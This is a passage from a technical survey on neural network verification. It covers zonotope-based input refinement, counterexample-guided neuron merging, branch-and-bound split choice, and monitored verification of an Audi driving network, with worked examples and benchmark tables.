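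Björklund and colleagues also analyzed Kotha and colleagues' classifier for unfamiliar inputs. They obtained an outer bound with coverage 1.1 in 2.9 seconds and an inner bound with coverage 0.9 in 6.9 seconds. The inner bound contains only inputs that the network is certain to accept as familiar, a guarantee that INVPROP's result lacked.

RF-ProVe, a method by Marzari and colleagues, gives up certainty to handle harder cases. It uses decision trees to propose boxes of inputs, then draws random samples from each box and keeps the box only if every sample has the target output. Confidence of 1 − δ that at least a fraction R of the box has that output requires ln δ / ln R samples. For 99.9% confidence and a fraction of 99%, that is 688 samples. If the target is a wrong output, a kept box may still contain some harmless inputs, but each of the 688 samples is a confirmed counterexample.

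A set of bad inputs can also be more useful for retraining than a single one. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) uses a related method to train networks that certify the safety of a controlled system, so that they need fewer rounds of verification and retraining.

### Zonotopes and shared coordinates

Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, carry the output condition back in a different way, using a shape called a zonotope. A zonotope is the set of points

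c + Gβ, where every entry of β lies between −1 and 1.

Here c is the centre and G is a matrix. The possible values of β form a cube, or a higher-dimensional version of one, and G projects this cube onto the space of interest to give the zonotope. For example, projecting a three-dimensional cube onto a plane can give a hexagon.

A linear layer changes c and G but not β. To enclose a ReLU, Koller and colleagues replace it with a straight line plus an error range, and each error range adds a new coordinate to β. The original coordinates still refer to the same inputs, so the same cube of β values maps to both the input set and the output enclosure. A condition on the output is therefore also a condition on coordinates that describe the input.

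Their first example has two inputs, each between about −0.707 and 0.707:

x1 = β1/√2 and x2 = β2/√2.

The linear layer produces

h1 = 1 + β1/2 − β2/2 and h2 = β1/2 + β2/2.

Since h1 ranges from 0 to 2, its ReLU changes nothing. But h2 ranges from −1 to 1, so Koller and colleagues enclose its ReLU between h2/2 and h2/2 + 1/2. They describe this range with a third coordinate:

y1 = 1 + β1/2 − β2/2,

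y2 = 1/4 + β1/4 + β2/4 + β3/4.

Suppose an output is unsafe if y1 is at least 1.5. Substituting the formula for y1 gives β1 − β2 ≥ 1, which in terms of the inputs is x1 − x2 ≥ 1/√2. One eighth of the input square satisfies this condition, so the method can discard the rest. No ReLU error affects y1, so in this case the remaining inputs are exactly the unsafe ones.

If the unsafe condition were y2 ≥ 0.8 instead, it would become β1 + β2 + β3 ≥ 2.2. Since the error coordinate β3 could be as high as 1, the method would have to keep every input with β1 + β2 ≥ 1.2. The real network reaches 0.8 only when β1 + β2 ≥ 1.6, so the inputs between these two limits are harmless, but the method can't exclude them using the enclosure.

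Koller and colleagues' Proposition 2 states the general rule. Write the output enclosure as y = c_y + Gβ + Eε, where β now contains only the input coordinates and ε contains the error coordinates. If the unsafe outputs satisfy Ay ≤ b, then every unsafe input satisfies

AGβ ≤ b − Ac_y + |AE|1.

The last term sums the absolute values in each row of AE, which is the most the errors could contribute. The proof substitutes the enclosure into Ay ≤ b, moves the errors to the right-hand side and gives them the values that loosen each constraint most. The result is an outer bound on the unsafe inputs.

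As with INVPROP, repeating the step can tighten the bound, because a smaller input set reduces the ReLU errors. Finding the exact limits of the reduced set would again require solving linear programs, so Koller and colleagues use a simple formula that gives a slightly larger box. In the example, β1 − β2 ≥ 1 implies that β1 is at least 0 and β2 is at most 0. This box covers a quarter of the original square, while the reduced set itself covers an eighth. Within the box, h2 ranges only from −0.5 to 0.5, which halves the error of its ReLU.

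### From the edge of the enclosure to a candidate

The shared coordinates also provide candidates. If the enclosure overlaps the unsafe set, Koller and colleagues look for the point of the enclosure that goes furthest in the unsafe direction. This needs no search, because each coordinate can go to whichever end of its range, −1 or 1, makes the output worse. For row A_i of the unsafe condition, the choice is

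β = −sign(A_i G).

Koller and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but with their definition of the unsafe set that would select the safest point.

In the example with y1 ≥ 1.5, the worst choice is β1 = 1 and β2 = −1, which corresponds to the input (0.707, −0.707). One forward pass gives the output (2, 0), so this is a real counterexample. Because the candidate already includes a permitted input, the method doesn't need to search for a preimage, which was a major difficulty for DLV.

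The check can still fail, because the forward pass computes the network's true values, without the errors that made the enclosure's output look unsafe. In the small network, let x range from −0.5 to 0.5 and suppose outputs above 0.4 are wrong. The straight-line parts of the two ReLUs, x/2 and −x/2, cancel, so the enclosure of the output runs from 0 to 0.5 and depends only on the errors, not on x. The formula therefore returns the centre of the input range, x = 0, where the true output is 0. This candidate is spurious, even though x = 0.5 is a counterexample.

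After a failed check, the algorithm splits the current set, shrinks the parts using Proposition 2 and puts them in a queue. Splitting the small network's region at zero removes the ReLU errors, and the next candidate on the right-hand side is x = 0.5. If the queue becomes empty before the algorithm finds a counterexample, the network is safe.

### What the refinement saves

Koller and colleagues measured how many subproblems the algorithm processed on ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues used. Network-wise refinement carries the unsafe condition from the output to the input in one step. Layer-wise refinement carries it back one layer at a time, so only the errors from later layers matter at each layer.

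| Refinement | Average subproblems, property 1 | Average subproblems, property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,073.4 | 24,785.6 |
| Network-wise | 406.9 | 1,983.0 |
| Layer-wise | 406.1 | 1,024.3 |

For property 3, layer-wise refinement reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, leaving about half as many as network-wise refinement did. For property 1, the two methods left almost the same number.

Refinement reduces solving time by less than it reduces the number of subproblems, because refining each one takes extra work. In a later version of the paper, Koller and colleagues report that, across ACAS Xu as a whole, refinement reduced the average number of subproblems from 1,611.2 to 651.5 and the longest solving time from 32.5 to 15.1 seconds. The longest time for one iteration, however, rose from 119 to 303 milliseconds. The tool solved 99.5% of the instances with or without refinement.

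Refinement helped more on safenlp, where it raised the share of solved instances from 80.8% to 89.2%. This benchmark consists of sentence classifiers whose inputs are lists of numbers that need not correspond to any sentence.

Koller and colleagues also used safenlp to compare ways of finding counterexamples. In the May 2025 version, candidates from the edge of the enclosure falsified 621 of the 1,080 instances. The fast gradient sign method, which takes one step in the direction that increases the network's error, falsified 274, and testing the centre point falsified 176. The later version limits each method to 50 iterations and reports 647 for the enclosure and 257 for the gradient method. The enclosure candidates clearly outperformed the one-step attack, but Koller and colleagues didn't compare them with PGD, which is usually stronger than a one-step attack.

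### Comparison with other verifiers

The May 2025 version compares the tool with the five best verifiers from the 2024 neural network verification competition. The figures are the percentages of instances that each tool proved safe or falsified.

| Benchmark | Koller and colleagues | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 98.9 | 100 | 98.9 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.5 |
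| collins-rul-cnn | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.5 | 100 | 100 |
| cora | 80.0 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 14.4 |
| dist-shift | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.8 | – |
| metaroom | 96.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 53.0 | 46.0 |
| safenlp | 84.3 | 100 | 90.5 | 79.9 | 62.5 | 89.2 |
| tllverifybench | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93.8 | 56.2 |

Koller and colleagues' tool matched the best result on three of the seven benchmarks, but α,β-CROWN did at least as well on all seven. On safenlp, Koller and colleagues' tool proved 289 instances safe and falsified 621, while α,β-CROWN proved 421 safe and falsified 659. Most of the gap was in proofs, so the tool's candidate perturbations were nearly as effective as α,β-CROWN's search, but its enclosures were often too loose to complete a proof.

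Koller and colleagues ran their tool on a server with a more powerful graphics processor than the competition computers used for the other tools. For the later version, they used a laptop with less graphics memory than the competition computers and still improved several results, including safenlp, which rose to 89.2%, so the hardware doesn't explain the tool's performance.

The method then entered the 2025 competition as part of a toolbox called CORA. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that CORA came fourth of seven and α,β-CROWN came first. The ranking adds up scores across benchmarks, and CORA entered only nine of them, while α,β-CROWN entered them all.

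By then α,β-CROWN had gained a related refinement, *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which uses linear constraints from bound propagation to cut away inputs that are already verified or irrelevant to a subproblem, and to tighten the bounds on hidden neurons. Like INVPROP and the zonotope method, it runs on graphics processors without an external solver. The α,β-CROWN team told the competition's organisers that the method could cut both problem size and running time by more than half when verifying neural Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system is stable.

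## Merging hidden neurons and learning from spurious counterexamples

When a candidate fails its check, Koller and colleagues split the input set and continue. The failed candidate, called a spurious counterexample, can also guide the refinement, because the simplified network and the real one behave differently on it. Comparing the two networks neuron by neuron shows where the simplification is too coarse. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a scheme introduced in 2000 for verifying other kinds of systems, makes such comparisons in a loop. A verifier analyzes a simplified system, checks any candidate on the real one, and uses a failed candidate to decide which part of the simplification to undo.

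Elboher and colleagues, who presented their method in 2020, simplify a network by merging its hidden neurons.

### Merging without hiding an error

The method assumes a network with a single output, where any value above a threshold c is wrong. Robustness fits this form if the output is a rival class's score minus the correct class's score. The merged network's output must never be lower than the original's, so if it stays at or below c throughout the perturbation region, the original's does too.

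Whether a merge raises or lowers the network's output depends on the neurons involved, so Elboher and colleagues first sort neurons into four types based on two properties. A neuron is positive if all its outgoing weights are positive, and negative if they are all negative. It is also increasing if raising its value raises the output, or decreasing if raising its value lowers the output.

Most neurons fit none of the four types, because their outgoing weights have mixed signs. The method therefore replaces each neuron with up to four copies, working backwards from the output. Each copy keeps all the incoming weights, so it has the same value as the original, but keeps only the outgoing weights that suit its type. Together the copies pass on what the original neuron did, so the network's output doesn't change.

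Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer and have the same type. When both are increasing, the merged neuron takes the larger of their two weights from each neuron in the previous layer, so its value is at least as high as either of theirs. When both are decreasing, it takes the smaller weight. In both cases, its outgoing weights are the sums of theirs. No merge can lower the network's output as long as the inputs to the merged neuron are not negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, but a network whose own inputs can be negative would need a constant added to them first.

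Merging as far as possible leaves at most four neurons in each hidden layer. The input layer doesn't change, so a candidate counterexample is already an input in the perturbation region, and there is no need to search for a preimage. One forward pass through the original network shows whether the candidate is a real counterexample, provided the pass uses the same arithmetic as the deployed network.

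### Which neuron to split off

Elboher and colleagues illustrate refinement with three neurons, all positive and increasing:

v1 = ReLU(x1 − 2x2), v2 = ReLU(4x1 − x2), v3 = ReLU(2x1 − 3x2).

The outgoing weights of v1 and v2 add up to 8, and v3 has an outgoing weight of 4. Taking all three as 4 keeps the arithmetic simple. Merging the three neurons gives ReLU(4x1 − x2) with an outgoing weight of 12.

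For the input (1, 0), the original neurons have the values 1, 4 and 2, so the output is 28. The merged neuron has the value 4, so the merged network's output is 48. If outputs above 35 are wrong, (1, 0) is a spurious candidate.

The method scores each neuron to choose which one to split off. For every incoming connection, it multiplies how much merging changed the weight by how much merging changed the neuron's value at the spurious input. The largest product is the neuron's score.

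| Neuron | Largest change in weight | Change in value | Score | Output at (1, 0) after splitting it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 36 |
| v2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| v3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 40 |

The method splits off v1, which has the highest score. With these outgoing weights, the output only falls to 36, so the candidate still looks like an error and the method has to refine again. Splitting off v2 would have removed the candidate in one step. The score of v2 is zero because the merged neuron has the same weights as v2, but that also means v2 is the source of the high weights that merging gives the other two. Splitting off v2 removes the most error at this input however v1 and v2 divide the 8 between them. The score is only a rule of thumb, and a poor choice makes the method slower but can't make the answer wrong.

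### Why the loop ends and where the time goes

All the merging happens before the first query, and every refinement undoes some of it. After finitely many refinements, the network computes the same outputs as the original, so no candidate can be spurious. The loop therefore ends if the underlying verifier always finishes.

The check takes almost no time. A forward pass through one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks needs about 13,000 multiplications, whereas a single verification query can run for hours. Each refinement requires another query on a slightly larger network. In the worst case, the method runs many inconclusive queries and then has to verify a network with up to four times as many hidden neurons as the original. *Residual reasoning*, described in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022), aims to reduce this computation by reusing information the verifier derived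 in earlier queries.

Elboher and colleagues compared starting with neurons merged as far as possible against a more cautious approach, which stops merging when the merged network gives a wrong output for one of a set of sample inputs. Full merging almost always took less time, perhaps because its first queries are so easy, although they had expected the cautious approach to need fewer refinements and so be faster. In the full-merging runs that finished, the final network averaged 268.8 nodes, including inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in the original.

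They then compared full merging with plain Marabou, a verifier developed from Reluplex. Both versions used Marabou to answer the queries, with a 20-hour limit.

| Queries on ACAS Xu | Measure | With merging | Plain Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 (two properties on 45 networks) | Solved | 58 | 35 |
| | Median time where both succeeded | 1,045 s | 63,671 s |
| 900 on robustness | Solved | 805 | 893 |
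| | Median time where both succeeded | 0.026 s | 15.07 s |

On the 90 queries, merging reduced the median time from almost 18 hours to about 17 minutes. The final networks in these runs averaged 385 nodes, more than the original 310, so the number of nodes does not reliably indicate how hard a network is to verify. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

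The robustness results are less favourable. Merging solved most queries almost instantly, with final networks averaging 104.4 nodes, but it left 95 unsolved, compared with 7 for plain Marabou. Elboher and colleagues had meant these queries to be fairly easy, so they chose inputs for which the network's output strongly favoured one answer.

### Tightening the threshold as well

Merging many neurons can raise a network's outputs so much that nearly every input appears to be a counterexample. In *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification*, Cohen, Elboher and colleagues (2022) compensate by raising the output threshold.

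Their example has one input x between 20 and 21. Two hidden neurons receive it with weights 10 and 1 and pass their values on with weights 3 and 4, so the output is 34x, which is at most 714. Outputs above 800 count as wrong. Merging the two neurons gives an output of 70x, which is at least 1,400, so every input becomes a spurious candidate.

But the merged output is at least 1,400 − 714 = 686 higher than the original, so an original output above 800 would mean a merged output above 1,486. The merged output never exceeds 1,470, so the property holds, and the proof needs no refinement.

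This works only if the merged network's lowest output is above the original's highest. If x could range from 10 to 21, the lowest merged output would be 700, which is below 714, so the threshold would have to stay at 800. The method also needs good bounds on both outputs. On 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries with a two-hour limit, it finished 851 with bounds that track how neurons depend on the input and 397 with simple intervals. The older merging method also finished 397, so simple intervals seem to have added little.

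Across ACAS Xu and three MNIST networks, tightening the threshold raised the number of finished queries from 1,618 to 2,674. On one of the MNIST networks, the number fell from 595 to 529. Cohen and colleagues compared their tool only with the older merging method, so these figures don't measure how much it improves on plain Marabou.

### Freezing neurons and keeping track of the order

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, found a simpler preparation that only separates increasing neurons from decreasing ones, so it at most doubles the network's size. Their tool, NARv, can also freeze a neuron by replacing it with a constant, which is the neuron's highest possible value if it is increasing and its lowest if it is decreasing. In one of their examples, merging two neurons raises the output for an input from 5 to 15, while freezing one of them raises it only to 7.

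Liu and colleagues also corrected Elboher and colleagues' claim that the order of merges doesn't matter, only which neurons end up together. The claim fails when the merges are in neighbouring layers. Suppose a1 feeds b1 and b2 with weights 3 and 1, and a2 feeds them with weights 1 and 3. Merging a1 with a2 first gives both b neurons a weight of 4, and then merging b1 with b2 leaves 4. Merging b1 with b2 first leaves a weight of 3 from each a neuron, and then merging a1 with a2 gives 6. Undoing merges in the wrong order could produce a network in which verification misses errors, so NARv records which steps depend on which.

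Liu and colleagues ran NARv and both versions of the older method on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries at each of several perturbation sizes, with a one-hour limit.

| Perturbation | Measure | NARv | Older method, cautious merging | Older method, full merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Solved | 888 | 892 | 884 |
| 0.01 | Average time | 49.8 s | 629.2 s | 1,373.4 s |
| 0.04 | Solved | 886 | 327 | 233 |
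| 0.04 | Average time | 169.5 s | 2,742.4 s | 3,034.6 s |
| 0.04 | Average hidden neurons at the end | 229 | 884 | 684 |

They describe NARv as 11.6 to 26.6 times faster. Both figures come from the smallest perturbation, where the older method took 12.6 and 27.6 times as long as NARv but solved almost the same number of queries. The difference in solved queries at a perturbation of 0.04 is stronger evidence for NARv.

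In these results, unlike the earlier ones, cautious merging beat full merging, and the older method's final networks were more than twice the size of the original, which has 300 hidden neurons. The two groups used different queries and time limits, which may explain the disagreement, but the small networks in the 2020 robustness test may still not be typical.

NARv also improved on plain Marabou on hard queries. With a ten-hour limit on an MNIST network, it solved 20 of 25 queries when each pixel could change by 0.05, while Marabou solved 7. With changes of 0.02, both solved all 25, and Marabou was faster, averaging 60 seconds to NARv's 100.

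The gains over current verifiers are smaller. *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement* (2025) presents ARVerifier, which chooses neurons to merge by comparing their ranges, weights and values on particular inputs. It reduced verification time by up to 11.61% when combined with α,β-CROWN and up to 12.20% with Marabou. Merging can also help produce proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a method that proves a property on a merged network, and refines that network if it gives a spurious counterexample.

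### Cutting connections in convolutional networks

Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, simplify a network by computing a range for a hidden neuron, removing its incoming connections and letting the verifier choose any value in the range. They can then leave out earlier neurons that no longer affect the output. This helps most in convolutional networks because each neuron there has few connections.

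A candidate now contains an input and freely chosen hidden values. For example, suppose a network has h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x) and output h1 + h2, where x ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. If h2 loses its connection to x, the verifier can choose x = 0.5 and h2 = 0.5, giving an output of 1. The check ignores the chosen value of h2 and runs the original network on x = 0.5, where the output is 0.5.

Unlike DLV, this method doesn't look for an input that would produce the hidden values. That makes the check fast but can discard a useful candidate. The method starts by cutting every neuron in one layer, which disconnects the input from the output. The input in the first candidate is therefore arbitrary, so the check would find an error only by chance. Ostrovsky and colleagues suggest correcting the hidden values in spurious candidates to turn them into real counterexamples, but leave this to future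 work.

Given 900 robustness queries for three MNIST networks and a one-hour limit, the method solved 1.13 times as many as plain Marabou. On queries that both solved, it took 15.7% less time on average. Nearly all the benefit came from robust cases, including 61 that plain Marabou could not finish. When a real counterexample existed, the method was no faster and often had to restore the whole network, which is consistent with the early checks rarely testing a promising input.

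The rule for choosing which neurons to restore made little difference, even compared with choosing at random. None of the rules used the spurious candidate.

### A case where refinement brought no gain

Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, used the spurious candidate, but this didn't help. Their tool, NeVer2, computes a set containing every output the network could produce, picks a random wrong output from that set, and searches for an input that produces it. They judged gradient descent too likely to get stuck, so the tool samples inputs, keeps the one whose output is closest to the target, and samples again around it.

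If the search finds no real counterexample, the tool estimates how much each neuron contributed to the output at the closest input. It combines this estimate with the size of each neuron's relaxation error to choose which neurons to treat exactly, then runs the analysis once more.

Demarchi and Guidotti tested this on nine ACAS Xu cases in which the property was true but the coarse analysis could not prove it. NeVer2's existing method, which looks only at the relaxation errors, proved all nine. Because the new method samples randomly, they ran two versions of it ten times on each case. One version succeeded in 58 of the 90 runs and the other in 55, and neither consistently saved time. All the methods used exact analysis on the same number of neurons, so the difference in results came from which neurons they chose.

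Their explanation is that the existing method chooses neurons layer by layer, based on how treating earlier layers exactly has changed the errors in the next one, whereas the new method ranks all the neurons in advance. The new method also refines only once, so unlike the merging methods, it can't recover from a poor choice.

### Splitting a query into cases

Many current verifiers keep every neuron and refine the relaxation instead. They use branch and bound, which splits a query into cases, bounds the output in each, and splits any undecided case again. They commonly split on whether a chosen ReLU is active or inactive, as PREMAP also does. This split removes that ReLU's relaxation error.

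For example, let x range from −1 to 1, with

h1 = ReLU(x), h2 = ReLU(−x), output = h1 + h2 − |h1 − h2|.

Suppose outputs above 0.5 are wrong. The relaxation allows h1 to reach (x + 1)/2 and h2 to reach (1 − x)/2. At x = 0 both can be 0.5, which gives an output of 1. A forward pass at x = 0 gives h1 = h2 = 0 and an output of 0, so the candidate is spurious.

Splitting on the sign of x removes the error. If x ≥ 0, then h1 = x, h2 = 0, and the output is x − x = 0. If x ≤ 0, then h1 = 0, h2 = −x, and the output is again 0. The two cases cover the whole region, so the network is safe.

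*Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) gives the general rule. The verifier runs the real network on the input from the relaxed solution. If the output is correct, at least one ReLU in the relaxed solution must have a value that the real function would not give. Making any such ReLU exact excludes that solution, but other spurious solutions may remain, so the verifier may have to split many times.

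### Choosing splits at the spurious point

The rule doesn't specify which ReLU to split first. Li, Song and Li (2026) point out in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* that the usual methods choose a neuron by how wide its range is or how much splitting it is expected to help on average, not by the error at the point where the proof failed.

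In one example, two neurons affect the output equally. Neuron A receives values from −2 to 18, and neuron B from −4 to 4. At the spurious point, A receives 8 and B receives 0. The relaxation lets A output up to 0.9 × 8 + 1.8 = 9, which is 1 above its true value, and B up to 2, which is 2 above its true value. Splitting B therefore removes twice as much error at that point, even though A has the wider range.

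Li and colleagues find the point using a bound that α,β-CROWN has already computed, a linear function w·x + b that is never above a margin m(x). Like Koller and colleagues' zonotope method, theirs moves each coordinate to the worse end of its range, here the end that makes w·x + b lower. For example, if w = (2, −3) and both inputs are between 0 and 1, the point is (0, 1).

A linear program could find the exact worst point of the relaxation, but linear programming solvers mostly run on CPUs and would slow down α,β-CROWN, which handles thousands of cases at once on a GPU. A gradient attack would be fast, but when it fails, it returns a point that doesn't violate the property even in the relaxation, so the point doesn't show what blocked the proof.

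The formula searches the whole input box without applying the conditions that earlier splits added, so the point it finds may belong to a different case and may be a poor basis for choosing the next split.

Li and colleagues score each neuron by multiplying its influence on the bound by the gap between the relaxation's upper line and the neuron's true value at the point. They count only neurons for which the bound uses the upper line. The verifier can already improve the lower line by adjusting its slope, but the upper line stays fixed until a split changes the neuron's range.

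The method was compared with two existing ways to choose splits in α,β-CROWN. BaBSR estimates how much each split would improve the bound, and FSB tries several promising splits before choosing one.

| Network | Measure | BaBSR | Spurious point | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | Average branches | 1,699 | 8 | 6 |
| | Average time | 9.80 s | 7.07 s | 10.27 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | Average branches | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 |
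| | Average time | 25.18 s | 30.90 s | 19.61 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | Average branches | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 |
| | Average time | 40.66 s | 29.37 s | 26.11 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | Average branches | 911 | 996 | 651 |
| | Average time | 8.53 s | 9.64 s | 8.40 s |

The new method beat BaBSR on average on the Deep and Base networks but not on the other two. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and the least time on three. The new method compares better on typical queries than on average. On the Wide network, its median time was 3.04 seconds, compared with 4.39 for BaBSR and 3.43 for FSB, but a few hard queries raised its average.

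Further tests suggest that the spurious point accounts for only part of the gain. On the Deep network, measuring the gaps at the centre of the input region instead of at the spurious point raised the average from 8 branches to 11, still far below BaBSR's 1,699. On the Wide network, using the spurious point reduced the average from 79,847 branches to 52,884, but BaBSR needed fewer branches than either version. Counting only the upper line mattered more. On the Deep queries that both versions solved, counting both lines raised the average from 9 branches to 976.

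Relaxed results can also help decide which case to examine next. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) ranks cases by how badly the relaxed network violates the property and by how many splits led to the case. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes Oliva, a tool that also starts with the cases most likely to contain a real counterexample. Finding one ends the search immediately. If none exists, Oliva still has to work through the cases, but the ordering adds little time.

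*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) extends branch and bound to properties that relate several runs of a network. When a candidate counterexample turns out to be spurious, its algorithm splits on the sign of the difference between paired neurons rather than on whether a single neuron is active.

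## Verifying a driving network from a late layer

Unlike robustness properties, safety properties for a driving network usually concern a whole kind of scene, such as every image in which the road bends to the right. Such conditions are hard to express in pixels. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem with a network that Audi had developed as a standby system. The network reads camera images and computes the next waypoint and orientation for the car to follow.

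They solved this by verifying only the last few layers and using a check that runs in the car instead of mapping anything back to an image.

### A classifier in place of a condition

People can see whether a road bends to the right, so they can label a set of images. Cheng and colleagues use the labels to train a small classifier, c, that reads the activation at a layer close to the output and returns 1 for a right bend and 0 otherwise. The classifier and the back part B of the driving network read the same activation, so the safety question no longer mentions pixels:

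Is there an activation a with c(a) = 1 for which B(a) is a dangerous output?

A dangerous output is one that satisfies a chosen list of linear inequalities, such as a waypoint far to the left.

Under Lemma 1 of the paper, if no list of numbers of the right length meets both conditions, the network is safe whenever the road bends right, because every image produces a list of that length. Lemma 2 uses the enclosure argument again to narrow the search to a set S that contains the activations of all possible inputs. Both lemmas assume that the classifier is right about every input. If the classifier misses a right bend in an image, then c(a) = 0 and the search would skip that image.

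One way to obtain S is to let every pixel take any value from 0 to 1 and propagate these ranges through the front part. Cheng and colleagues report that verification using this S always produced counterexamples, but that the images looked nothing like what a car's camera would record. Some had no texture, and experts rejected them.

These counterexamples were not spurious in the sense used so far, because the images lie in the permitted region and the network gives the wrong output for them. The problem was the region, where almost no images show a road. If the classifier reported a right bend in an image without texture, it was also wrong, and the assumption behind the lemmas fails for such images.

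### Bounds from training data and a monitor in the car

Cheng and colleagues therefore replaced S with a smaller set. They ran the training images through the front part, recorded the late-layer activations, and enclosed them in a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape defined by linear inequalities. They then tried to prove the property inside the polyhedron. Other images might produce activations outside it, so the car has to check each new activation while driving and raise a warning if it falls outside.

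A box around the training activations was often too coarse for the proof. Suppose the layer has two neurons and three training images produce the activations (0.1, 0.2), (0.5, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.7). The classifier outputs "right bend" when a1 + a2 is at least 1, and the network steers left by a1 − a2, which is dangerous above 0.3. The box contains (0.8, 0.2), where the classifier outputs "right bend" and the network steers left by 0.6, so the proof fails.

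In the training data, however, a1 and a2 never differ by more than 0.1. Adding this limit to the box restricts left steering to 0.1, and the proof succeeds. The monitor has to check the same limit. An image that produces (0.7, 0.3) would pass the box test but trigger a warning because the values differ by 0.4.

Cheng and colleagues recorded such differences only between neighbouring neurons, which a graphics processor can compute quickly. The order of neurons in a fully connected layer is arbitrary, so the pairs with the most closely related values may not be neighbours.

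### What the proof guarantees

For any image, if the monitor finds its activation inside the polyhedron and the classifier would report a right bend, the network does not give the dangerous output.

The proof doesn't apply in two cases. When the activation is outside the polyhedron, the car gets a warning and needs some other safe way to continue. When the classifier misses a right bend, there may be no warning.

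Cheng and colleagues describe the second gap with probabilities for the four possible cases:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reports a right bend | α | β |
| Classifier reports none | γ | 1 − α − β − γ |

Only γ weakens the guarantee, which holds with probability 1 − γ. The proof also covers the images counted in β, so they don't weaken the guarantee, but covering them may make the proof harder to find.

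γ is the share of all images, not just of those showing right bends, in which the classifier misses a right bend. If 10% of images show a right bend and the classifier misses one in five of these, γ is 0.02. The guarantee then holds with probability 98%, yet it leaves out 20% of the right bends. Cheng and colleagues add the condition that the network must give a safe output for every training image of a right bend that the classifier misses. γ has to be estimated from data, and the estimate is useful only if the car meets roads like those in the data.

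A car that can run the monitor could also run the classifier and compare its answer with the steering output. This comparison needs no proof and would catch every case in which the classifier reports a right bend and the network steers far left, inside or outside the polyhedron. With the proof, however, engineers know before the car drives that this conflict cannot occur as long as the monitor raises no alarm.

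### Steering left, steering straight and traffic in the next lane

The training data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and different lanes. The last layers of the Audi network contain only ReLUs and batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts each value. Cheng and colleagues could therefore use mixed-integer linear programming, an exact method in which whole-number variables record which ReLUs are active. They report no running times or network sizes.

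They proved, subject to the monitor, that the network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight when the road bends right, which they suspected was due to a limitation of the network itself. The definition of the condition may also contribute. The classifier has to switch from 0 to 1 at some degree of bend, and if it switches at a gentle bend, steering nearly straight may be correct there.

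When an exact solver finishes without a proof, it has found an activation that violates the property. Here that would be a point in the polyhedron where the classifier reports a right bend and the network steers straight. The solver doesn't provide an image that produces this activation. If a photograph of a real right bend produces it, the network has a fault. But the activation might instead come from an image that the classifier mistakes for a right bend, or no image might produce it.

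Searching for a preimage, as DLV does, would settle only part of this. The solver might return another image without texture, and someone would still have to decide whether a car's camera could ever capture it.

For some conditions, the method failed before verification began. Cheng and colleagues tried to train a classifier to detect traffic in adjacent lanes, but it did little better than random guessing. They explain this with the information bottleneck theory, which holds that a network that turns a large input into a small output discards information irrelevant to the output. The waypoint may not depend on traffic in adjacent lanes, so the late layers need not represent that traffic.

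A later cut leaves fewer layers to verify, but also fewer conditions that a classifier can read, which limits how late the cut can be. If a layer contains no information about the traffic, the output can't depend on the traffic either, and a condition on the traffic doesn't help the proof. The verifier would have to show that the output is safe for every activation in the polyhedron. In such cases, Cheng and colleagues suggest looking for real counterexamples by collecting more data or perturbing images.

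### Concepts from a vision-language model

*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids training a classifier for each condition. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, which represents both as lists of 512 numbers. The direction of a caption such as "a photo of a metallic object" represents the concept "metallic". A linear map, fitted to training images, converts the activations of the network under study into CLIP's representation.

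They applied this to ResNet18, an image classifier whose last layer is linear. One property they checked is that whenever the network outputs "truck", the concept "wheels" must be stronger than "ears". Because the map and the last layer are both linear, each check is a linear program that takes at most a few seconds to solve.

Like Cheng and colleagues, they found that checks over all possible inputs usually fail without giving useful counterexamples, so they searched boxes around the activations of training images. Translating activations into CLIP's representation adds another source of error. In one example, CLIP correctly classified a picture of a plane, but the translated ResNet18 activation was classified as a ship. A violation in the box could therefore come from the translation rather than the network, and like the Audi candidates, it comes without a corresponding image.

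### False alarms and repairs

A monitor is practical only if it rarely interrupts normal driving. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes an early monitor that recorded which neurons were active together on the training images. A version that accepted only the recorded patterns flagged about 32.92% of images on a traffic-sign network that misclassified about 3.27%.

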